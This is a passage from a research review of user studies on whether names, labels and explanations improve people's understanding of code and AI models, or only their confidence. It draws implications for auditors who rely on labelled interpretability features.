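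Incomplete comments did more harm than incorrect ones, possibly because they are harder to catch by checking the code. Readers who check an incorrect comment can find that a claim is false, but the claims in an incomplete comment are all true, so checking them reveals no problem. If so, feature labels that are too broad deserve particular suspicion, because they also leave out a condition. For example, the label "animal" for a feature that is active only on pets omits the restriction to pets.

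Kaufman and colleagues listened to ten more programmers thinking aloud as they judged five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer first read the plain-language description and then looked at the code to confirm it. Programmers often tested an assertion with an example that would break it, but usually only after they began to suspect it was wrong. When they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong, they were mistaken in 7 of 12 cases. In the main experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it.

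### Novices and experts working with a language model

In real work, people can choose when to ask for a name or an explanation and whether to use it. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours in total as they reverse-engineered two programs written for the study. Each participant had a language model's help with one program, chosen at random, but not with the other. The model could summarise functions, rename functions and variables, suggest security flaws and answer questions. Participants then wrote up how the program worked and how to access a secret file. The researchers scored the write-ups from 0 to 8 and divided each score by the time taken.

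Novices learned almost twice as much per minute with the model's help (0.07 points instead of 0.04), which put them about level with the experts, who hardly benefited. The gain for novices may be smaller, because elsewhere the paper gives their rate without help as 0.06. The rate also reflects speed as much as understanding, since someone who learns the same amount in half the time scores twice as high.

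The results for names are more directly relevant to feature labels. People who named and annotated more of the code themselves understood the program better, but their understanding was not related to how much the model named and annotated. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes people commit to a hypothesis about the code, and that they don't make this commitment when the model chooses the name. It is equally possible that people who understand more find more things to name. The most promising combination was a summary from the model followed by a new name from the person, which was associated with faster understanding.

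The model also chose better names for familiar functions. For 13 functions that carried out standard, well-documented algorithms, it chose a suitable name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. For the other 37 functions, the rates were 57% for the model and 65% for people, which is not a significant difference. A planted flaw is more likely to resemble the unusual functions than the standard ones, so an average score for labels may overstate how reliable they are for such flaws.

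Ten write-ups produced with the model's help contained a misunderstanding, as did ten produced without it. But three people reported a security flaw that did not exist, all of them with the model's help. In each case the model had suggested the flaw, and the person had then spent more than three times as long as average on the function in question. An auditor who sees an alarming label might raise similar false alarms. These false reports were rare, and the models available to participants, such as GPT-4o, were much weaker than current ones. Better models should make fewer false suggestions, though people may also check their suggestions less.

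The study also gives some reason to show labels early. People who consulted the model only on their first visit to a function understood programs faster than the others (0.13 points per minute, compared with an average of 0.08). This seems to conflict with the idea that auditors should study a feature before reading its label. But participants chose when to ask for help, and those who understood a function quickly had less reason to ask again, so consulting the model early may not have made them faster.

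### How features differ from code

People can answer most questions about what code does by reading it. In the `postorder` example, anyone who doubted the names could find the line that showed whether they were accurate. Most of these experiments did not let participants run the code, but they could still trace it by hand, and at work they could have run it on a few test inputs.

An auditor can also test a feature on new texts or by steering the model, but the results may not settle what to call it. A feature labelled "deception" might be active on lies, sarcasm and bluffing in card games. It could be a deception feature that sometimes activates wrongly, or a feature for something broader, such as saying what one doesn't mean. There may be no correct label, because another sparse autoencoder trained on the same model could divide up the same activity differently.

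The name `searchChars` misled people, but the developer who chose it knew what the function was for. Researchers can also compare a tool's guesses with the names programmers originally chose. A model's feature has no original name, so nobody can say with the same certainty how often its label is wrong.

People are probably less likely to notice a wrong feature label than a wrong variable name. A programmer who trusts a bad name will often find out when the program does something unexpected, whereas an auditor who trusts a bad label may write a report and move on to the next model without finding out. Auditors also have far more to check, since a function has perhaps ten variables while a single audit can involve thousands of labelled features.

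## Experiments in which people predict a model's answers from explanations

An auditor who understands a model should be able to predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tried yet. Researchers who study explanations of AI test this by showing people a question and the model's answer, then asking them to predict its answer to a related question. People do this with and without an explanation of the first answer. If they predict better with the explanation, they have learned something about the model from it.

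These experiments explained single answers or simple prediction models, not internal features, so applying the results to feature labels is again an inference. But most of the experiments measured both how sure people were and how often they were right, which the experiments on satisfying names did not.

### How the prediction test works

Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 70-year-old patient and gives age as the main reason. Someone who believes that explanation will expect a different answer for a 40-year-old with the same symptoms. If the model gives the same answer for both, the explanation has misled them.

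Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define the gain from explanations in two ways. If $A$ is the share of correct guesses,

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. For example, if they are right 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 40, so the normalized gain is 25%. A negative gain means that the explanations misled people on the whole. (Mayne and colleagues had language models do the guessing, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%.)

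The related question must be close to the original one. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work, in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If people must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, they can understand its reasoning perfectly and still guess wrong, because they don't know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

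*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it is faithful to the model's workings, whether it seems coherent and understandable, and whether it helps people achieve their goals. The prediction test measures how well an explanation helps people. It gives only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation could reveal a useful fact about what the model believes without describing how the model reached its answer.

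### Twenty-eight people and a "robot"

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the test to 28 university student volunteers. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4 had answered 50 of them and explained its answers, by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying the answer afterwards.

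On each trial, participants saw a starter question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4), and a follow-up question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could reason about the robot's next answer. Then they guessed whether that answer would be yes or no and wrote a short note explaining their guess. They were told to predict the robot's answer even if they thought it would be wrong. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

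There were seven types of follow-up question. Language models wrote three types freely, and each of the other four changed the starter question in a particular way.

| Type of follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Imagines different circumstances (the sea is 4,000 metres higher) | 36% | 40% |
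| Adds a fact (the animal is a large wild tiger) | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a term ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The normalized gain was about 5%. Hong and Roth evaluated 100 questions of each type, so the two-point gain is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700. They report no significance test for this gain. If all the guesses were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time.

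If a rating of 1 meant a 50% chance of being right, 5 meant certainty, and the steps between were equal, average confidence would have risen from 78% to 92%, and overconfidence from about 16 percentage points to 29. This is only a rough illustration, because the ratings weren't probabilities.

Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they gave a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one participant had to predict an answer about free school lunches, and GPT-4's explanation had mentioned a programme that provides them to eligible students. Explanations helped less when the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. When the question imagined different circumstances, participants guessed worse than a coin toss, with or without explanations.

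Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading one that compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of people switching from a correct guess to an incorrect one. They picked such cases by hand, so we don't know how common they were.

### Other reasons for the rise in confidence

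All participants did the phase without explanations first. By the second phase they had practised the task, and Hong and Roth's examples suggest that they were also seeing the same questions again. Practice and repetition alone could have made participants more confident. They could also have improved accuracy, in which case the explanations contributed even less than two points.

The instructions may also have raised confidence. They encouraged people to quote the explanation and described it as covering the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although according to the paper, GPT-4 had written it about the starter question. Anyone who took the instructions literally would have had good reason to feel confident.

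All this probably does not account for a rise of more than a point on a five-point scale, but checking this would require a comparison group that goes through both phases without explanations.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and language models predict GPT-4's answers. Their evidence looks much stronger for language models, with average gains of about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to guess every time. In one typical comparison, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy from 48% to 81%, mostly because it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 57%. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

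### Deciding a case instead of predicting the model

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found no sign that explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. They recruited 320 people online, in eight groups of 40. Half the groups judged whether students would pass a class, and the others judged whether people's incomes were above a certain level. Each person judged 20 cases.

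All participants saw the facts of the case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants decided what was true, not what the model would say, and then rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7.

People's accuracy did not differ significantly between explanation styles, or between having an explanation and having none. But people with neutral explanations followed GPT-4o's prediction significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase in agreement came from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. This would explain why following a fairly accurate model more often did not make people more accurate.

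Marusich and colleagues tested whether people's more confident answers were more often correct, and found that this relationship was about as strong with explanations as without. But a general rise in confidence could be hard to see in this analysis. If an explanation made someone one point more confident in every answer, the answers they were most confident in would still be the ones most often correct. None of the researchers' three hypotheses was about average confidence.

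### Explanations judged by language models

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that favours explanations, but its judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The judges evaluated a program that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. They always saw the forecast and the data behind it, and sometimes also saw a short narrative, written by a language model, about which data had influenced the forecast most.

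In one of the five experiments, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. They were right 57.9% of the time with narratives and 53.3% without, not a significant difference. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 either way, but it tracked accuracy slightly better with narratives (p = 0.019). This is weak evidence because the researchers ran many statistical tests. By the researchers' measure, the judges were still overconfident in 71–77% of their wrong answers.

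Lukassen and colleagues' main finding is that narratives did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. They conclude that the narratives raised confidence merely by being there. In one experiment, some judges saw a narrative written about a different week, much like a placebo label.

| Narrative | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
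| About the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Confidence rose by about a tenth of a point, and the rise for the wrong narratives was just short of significant (p = 0.051). In another experiment, adding a narrative to the data it described did not significantly raise confidence.

The effect was clearest when Lukassen and colleagues distorted some of the inputs, for example by making winter consumption look unusually low, and asked the judges to decide which forecasts were unreliable. The judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they had no narratives, but only 15% when they did.

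But the judges also wrongly flagged fewer good forecasts with narratives, 1.7% instead of 5%. D-prime, which measures how well they told good forecasts from bad ones, was therefore about 1.1 both with and without narratives. The judges were more willing to accept any forecast when it came with a narrative, and because half the forecasts were bad, this lowered the share of correct verdicts from 62.5% to about 57%. An auditor with the same tendency would clear more flawed models.

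### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

An accurate explanation can also mislead people if they infer too much from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They used two models simple enough that they could guarantee every explanation was accurate. Each model estimated a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI).

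Every participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model, a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied, a sentence describing a small change that would have led to a different prediction, and the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much BMI and insulin mattered to the model, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the risk. Most people still answered "true" or "false" when asked whether higher values raised the risk.

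| Explanation | Accuracy on statements it could settle |
|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

On the statements that the explanations could not settle, accuracy was at most 39% for every kind of explanation. Average confidence was 67 out of 100 on these statements and 72 on the statements that the explanations could settle. If we treat these ratings as percentages, people were overconfident by more than 25 points on the statements that could not be settled and by about 8 points on the others. People who did well on the statements that could be settled did not do significantly better on the rest, so understanding an explanation did not stop them from reading too much into it.

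For the bar chart and the full model, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were also significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". This may partly reflect the form of the question, because "cannot infer" can feel like an admission of ignorance even when it is correct. Everyone in the study saw explanations, so the results don't show that explanations made people more confident.

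Xuan and colleagues also argue that explanations mislead people more when they are easier to understand. The map and the bar chart fit this pattern, but four kinds of explanation are too few to establish it.

Feature labels invite a similar mistake when an auditor takes an accurate label for a feature's inputs as a description of its effects.

### Whether felt understanding survives a test

People often think they understand how a bicycle or a rainbow works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who read explanations of an AI model have this illusion. The model estimated the risk that borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications, with the values that had raised the estimate in red and those that had lowered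 it in blue.

The study had 107 participants who worked alone online and 40 who worked with a moderator on a video call. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's predictions | 4.33 | not measured |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
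| After taking a prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. Online participants got 2.66 right on average and moderated participants got 2.85, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Both groups had learned something, but less than their ratings suggest. A rating of 4 meant participants thought they understood the relative importance of different facts about a borrower.

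The online participants' ratings of their own understanding fell significantly only after they saw their test results, not after they took the test. Their final ratings were lower than the ones they gave before seeing any explanations.

In moderated sessions, writing down how the model worked was enough to lower participants' ratings significantly. These participants spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 minutes for those online, so the exercise may work only for people who take it seriously. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants likewise became less impressed by empty technical terms after writing their own explanations.

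The final drop doesn't prove that people had been that overconfident, because a low score is discouraging and near misses counted as wrong on the six questions that asked people to choose one of five ranges. The researchers also didn't test people's predictions before showing them the explanations, so they could not measure how much the explanations improved them.

Chromik and colleagues list several possible causes of the illusion from earlier research. The one most relevant to feature labels is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. One participant noticed that the model estimated high risks for self-employed people in rural areas, but missed that other facts, such as the borrower's gender, also affected those estimates. A list of labelled features could lead people to make the same assumption, because it names many parts of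 a model without showing how they interact. However, Chromik and colleagues did not test whether names caused the illusion in their study.

### Why the results differ

Hong and Roth found that people's confidence rose a lot, while Marusich and colleagues found no substantial effect on calibration. These results may be compatible, since the first is about average confidence and the second is mainly about whether confidence tracks accuracy. Several differences in design could also have made confidence rise more in Hong and Roth's experiment.

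Their participants worked first without explanations and then with them, so they could see that they now had more information and may have felt they should be more confident. Marusich and colleagues used separate groups, so no participant could make this comparison. This design gives a cleaner estimate of the explanations' effect, but it needs more participants because people use confidence scales differently.

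The two teams also asked different questions. Hong and Roth asked people, before they guessed, whether they could reason about the robot's answer, which is close to asking whether they felt they understood it. Marusich and colleagues asked people how sure they were of a decision they had just made.

The explanations probably gave participants less new information in the study by Marusich and colleagues than in Hong and Roth's. All participants in the first study already had GPT-4o's prediction and the facts it was based on, and could draw on what they knew about students or incomes. Hong and Roth's participants had only a one-word answer until they saw the explanation.

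Feedback may matter most. Marusich and colleagues told people after each of 20 cases whether they had been right, so people could learn how far to trust GPT-4o and themselves. Hong and Roth describe no such feedback, and Chromik's online participants lowered their ratings only when they saw their results. Auditors seldom get such feedback, so in this respect auditing is more like Hong and Roth's experiment.

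## Experiments in which people look for a model's errors using named concepts

An auditor's main job is to notice when a model is wrong or relies on something it shouldn't. Several teams have asked people to do this using "concepts", which are properties, such as "striped chest", that some quantity inside the model is supposed to track. Named concepts are very similar to labelled features, though some of the experiments below showed people example images instead of names.

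### Emails and sparrows

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in, whereas researchers usually look for concepts in a model after training it. One part of the model, $g$, estimates from the input $x$ how strongly each concept on a short list is present. Another part, $f$, computes the answer from those estimates alone, so the prediction is $y = f(g(x))$. If a user changes one of the estimates by hand, $f$ recalculates the answer.

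*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether named concepts help people make better decisions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model had six concepts, three for each answer. For example, "time pressure" suggested fraud, and "striped chest" suggested a Savannah sparrow. Each concept appeared in a box that was blue if the model had detected it and grey if not.

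Everyone judged ten cases, and the model was right about eight of them. Nobody received feedback. The table shows how often people were right.

| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

People shown concepts did significantly better than people without AI, but not significantly better than people who saw only the prediction. They also did little better than the 80% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

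The two cases the model got wrong matter most to an auditor. For emails, people who saw concepts they couldn't change answered 68% of these cases correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047). Judging from the overall accuracy figures, both groups wrongly overruled about 13% of the model's correct predictions, so the people who saw concepts were not simply more willing to overrule it. They were better at telling its wrong predictions from its correct ones, with a d-prime of about 1.6 compared with 1.3. But people without AI did not do significantly worse on these emails than people with concepts, so the concepts may mainly have stopped the model's wrong answers from misleading people.

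For sparrows, the groups did not differ significantly when the model was wrong. When the model was correct, people with fixed concepts were right 90% of the time, compared with 74% for people without AI and 85% for people who saw only the prediction. The concept names may have made people more confident in correct predictions without helping them notice wrong ones.

Being able to change the concepts helped some people. In the sparrow experiment, people changed wrongly detected concepts 33% of the time and correctly detected ones 5% of the time. They were right in 88% of the cases where they changed something and 79% of the cases where they didn't. There was no such gain with emails. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did, and those who did may have been more motivated to begin with. Bogani and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Furby and colleagues,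 in which changing concepts seemed to help most when the model was less accurate. That experiment had only 13 people in each group.

### Wrong concepts and lower trust

A label can also make people trust a model less. Bogani and colleagues counted the wrong concepts shown with each sparrow photograph that the model had classified correctly. Among people who couldn't change the concepts, each additional wrong one multiplied the odds of accepting the correct prediction by 0.72. If someone would otherwise accept it 90% of the time, one wrong concept would lower that to about 87%. Wrong concepts did not have this effect among people who could change them.

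This is only weak evidence that wrong labels lower trust. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the fall in the first group was not significant on its own (p = 0.415). The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. They left out the emails because two researchers had agreed on which concepts an email contained only 74% of the time, compared with 90% for the sparrows.

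It was reasonable to doubt the sparrow model when it got a concept wrong, because its mistakes came from detecting concepts incorrectly. With the correct concepts, it would have classified all 59 test photographs correctly.

Some apparent mistakes may have come from the names, though. The researchers had reworded several concepts to make them clearer. The detector behind "crested head" was trained on photographs annotated "brown crown", and the one behind "warm-coloured eyebrow" had learned the colour of the nape, the back of the neck. Someone who looked for a crest and found none could have blamed the model even though its detector was working as trained. Likewise, a feature that seems to an auditor to misfire may only be mislabelled.

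In both experiments, people who had actually changed concepts were less inclined than people who saw only predictions to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This is another small sign of lower trust, but it comes from one of eight questions on the questionnaire, and overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

Concepts also had little effect on confidence. People rated how sure they were of each answer, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (a guess) to 6. For emails, confidence did not differ significantly among the four groups. For sparrows, median confidence was 4 among people who could change the concepts and 3 among people without AI, but no group with concepts was significantly more confident than the group with only the prediction.

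If 0 meant a 50% chance of being right and 6 meant certainty, with equal steps between, those medians would correspond to about 83% and 75%. The two groups were right 83% and 73% of the time, so the higher confidence looks justified. This comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that naming a model's internal quantities always makes people overconfident.

### Names that leave out the error

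People also have to decide how much a mismatch between a concept and the input matters. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to evaluate an AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. Müller simulated the AI, preparing all its decisions and explanations by hand. Each explanation was a set of five image snippets showing what the AI had supposedly seen in the scene. The examples in the table are for a scene of someone walking on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over all scenes.

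| Type of explanation | What the snippets show | Rating of the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Harmless generalization | people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | people walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | people in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to rate harmless generalizations as highly as exact matches, because such generalizations suggest that the AI has picked out what makes a scene dangerous. People rated them lower, and no better than snippets that all showed the same wrong action. But people did notice mistakes about the tracks, which matter far more for safety than mistakes about the action. Someone standing on the tracks is in about as much danger as someone walking on them, so it was sensible not to worry much about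 the action.

The participants also wrote a name for each set of snippets, and these names show how a label can hide an error. More than 90% of the names for both harmless generalizations and wrong actions mentioned where people were in relation to the tracks, but only 37% and 35%, respectively, mentioned what the people were doing. A name like "person on tracks" accurately describes both kinds of set, so an auditor who saw only the name couldn't tell whether the AI was generalizing or consistently mistaking walking for standing.

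People's ratings also depended heavily on whether they agreed with the decision. They gave the AI an average of 44 to 51 points when they agreed but the snippets were irrelevant, and only 33 to 41 points when they disagreed but the snippets matched exactly. This is partly because Müller asked how well the AI had done its job, which includes making the right decision. But an auditor who already believes that a model is sound might be similarly forgiving of odd features.

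### How many concepts people can use

People can easily check six concepts, but many explanations use far more. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 37 concepts explain why a model classified a photograph as a bedroom. "Bed" counts in favour of that classification, while "coffee table" and "sofa" count against it.

One experiment tested how many concepts people can handle, using 125 participants recruited online. Some marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in each photograph while a computer program added up the scores for four possible types of scene. Another group saw ten example photographs for each type of scene and no concepts.

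| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognized | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would have been correct 25% of the time. Results varied so much from person to person that the small advantage of concepts over examples could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favoured concepts, because the predictions in the first three rows came from the program's scores. The researchers chose photographs for which the program would always be right if people marked every concept correctly, so all the wrong predictions came from people's mistakes.

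When asked how many concepts they would like in an explanation, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32. A single token can activate hundreds of features in a large language model, though auditors, unlike these participants, don't have to check every one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed that a component's name can depend on the images used to choose it. They named 123 neurons of one model twice, using a different collection of labelled images each time, and 60 got very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other.

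### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues), the largest of these studies, tested four kinds of visual explanation with 950 people. None used verbal concepts. Two were heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photograph that count most towards a prediction. The other two matched parts of the photograph to similar patches from photographs the model had learned from.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 66–76% of the correct predictions, but also 54–67% of the wrong ones, depending on the kind of explanation and the set of photographs. D-prime, calculated from these averages, was between about 0 and 0.5, so people could hardly tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

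Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. That may be right, but people may instead have assumed that a computer is usually right. The experiment can't tell these apart because it had no comparison group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the names of the predicted categories were hidden so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

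A harder task reduced this problem by showing people four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and asking them to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. People picked the correct answer 34–71% of the time when the model's first choice was correct, but only 26–32% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations were therefore less useful when the model was wrong, which is when an auditor would need them most.

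The team also repeated part of this task after telling people what each photograph really showed. This should have made the task easier, but accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points in three of four comparisons and rose by 1 point in the fourth. With 50 people in each group, these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, the name may have led people, as the researchers suggest, to prefer heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, which didn't necessarily mean the prediction was correct.

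People's ratings of their own understanding hardly changed while they did the tasks, averaging 3.7 before and 3.8 after on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell to 3.5 once they saw how well they had done. Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop. Even so, people said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the largest margin for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

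### Planted biases in invented animals

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) provides a set of images for testing whether people can find a flaw that researchers deliberately put into a model, which none of the tasks so far asked them to do. The images show two made-up animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their limbs. Researchers can plant a bias by, for example, making most Peekies blue, so that a model learns to rely on colour as well as limb position. People have no prior knowledge of these animals that could help or mislead them.

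In a first test, 30 people looked at 150 of the images, sorted by how strongly the model favoured one animal or the other. Most (83%) realised that the model used limb position, but only 43% noticed that it also used colour, and 47% that it used the animal's rotation. These biases were therefore hard, but not impossible, to find from examples alone.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues compared this approach with two more elaborate ones in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw 50 sorted examples. A second saw counterfactuals, which are images altered to show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. A third saw concepts that a program had found in the model's activations. Each concept was unnamed and appeared as two rows of five images with some regions highlighted. Everyone judged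 whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

| Attribute | Examples | Counterfactuals | Unnamed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
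| Overall | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find, but overall they were not significantly better than plain examples. The counterfactuals also slightly changed the background, and some people took this as evidence that the background mattered.

People who saw the concepts did worse than chance. They called irrelevant attributes relevant far more often than they did relevant ones, so d-prime was about −1. One reason, judging by their written answers, may be that many expected a relevant part, such as the legs, to be highlighted by itself, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Highlighting a region also can't show whether its colour or its shape matters.

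This result is a point in favour of labels. The rows of images resemble an unlabelled feature page, which shows the auditor only top-activating examples with some words highlighted. A correct name such as "blue animal" might have prevented some of the confusion, but nobody tested a version with names. Names might not have helped much, because the concepts were only weakly related to the model's answers, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.34.

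Sixt and colleagues also report that in their pilot studies, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Reasons for random highlights

People interpret what they see even without labels. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews. The researchers coloured the words at random, but deeper red supposedly marked the words an AI had relied on more when judging whether the review was positive or negative. For each sentence, people rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model.

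The colour was people's only information about the model, and it had by far the largest influence on their ratings. But irrelevant things also affected the ratings. People rated words with strong emotional meaning higher, even when the colour was the same. Schuff and colleagues conclude that people partly answered the easier question of how important they themselves thought the word was. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words covered more of the screen with colour. Showing importance as bars instead of colour removed the effect of word length.

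Some people also invented reasons for the random colours. One saw "it" coloured deep red in a sentence ending "took care of it" and concluded that the AI must be judging each word by itself. Another thought the AI had probably not noticed a faintly coloured surname. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, describe such reasons as a result of the experiment. That overstates the evidence, because comments were optional and Schuff and colleagues did not count how many people invented reasons.

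An auditor who gets a feature without a label will probably make one up, and that label may reflect the auditor's expectations more than the model. People in an experiment's no-label condition would therefore still have labels in mind, though they may be less confident in their own guesses than in names shown on the screen.

Qu and colleagues tested ways of replacing such guesses with better explanations. They studied words that predict the opposite of what people would expect. In reviews of car products, for example, "fit" predicts a negative review, because customers mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit. The researchers divided 300 people into six groups and showed each group different kinds of evidence about such words. A pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive or negative made people more willing to accept that the word was a strong predictor. It did not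 make them significantly better at explaining why, and they did not find it especially helpful or trustworthy. Examples and common phrases containing the word helped people explain the connection, and combining these with the chart worked best.

Similarly, the score beside a feature label may make an auditor believe the label is right without helping them understand what the feature does, which is a reason to show examples as well.

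### When names helped, and who measured confidence

Only some of these experiments used named concepts, and even fewer measured how sure people were of their own judgments.

| Experiment | Did people see names for concepts? | Ratings related to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bogani and colleagues | Yes | Confidence in every answer |
| Müller | No, they wrote their own | None analysed |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Yes | None reported |
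| Kim and colleagues | No | Belief in the model's predictions, and felt understanding |
| Sixt and colleagues | No | None |
| Schuff and colleagues | No | None |

Of the studies here, only the one by Bogani and colleagues compared people with and without named concepts and also recorded their confidence in each answer. The names helped people catch the model's mistakes on emails, but did not help significantly on photographs of sparrows. In both tasks, people were not significantly more confident with the names than with the prediction alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people given longer lists of names took more time and missed more concepts, and their predictions did not improve.

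The email experiment was unusually favorable to named concepts because there were only six, participants could check each one by reading the email, and the model computed its answer from them. Auditors of large language models rarely have these advantages, so names could help them less than they helped these participants and raise their confidence more.

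## Audits with labelled features by specialists and by AI agents

No published experiment appears to have compared human auditors who were given feature labels with auditors who were not. Searches up to December 2026 found only related studies, such as the two described here, neither of which asked participants to find a flaw. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people wrote their own labels for two features of a vision model and then predicted how active those features would be on other images. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated how well machine-written explanations fitted 60 neurons.

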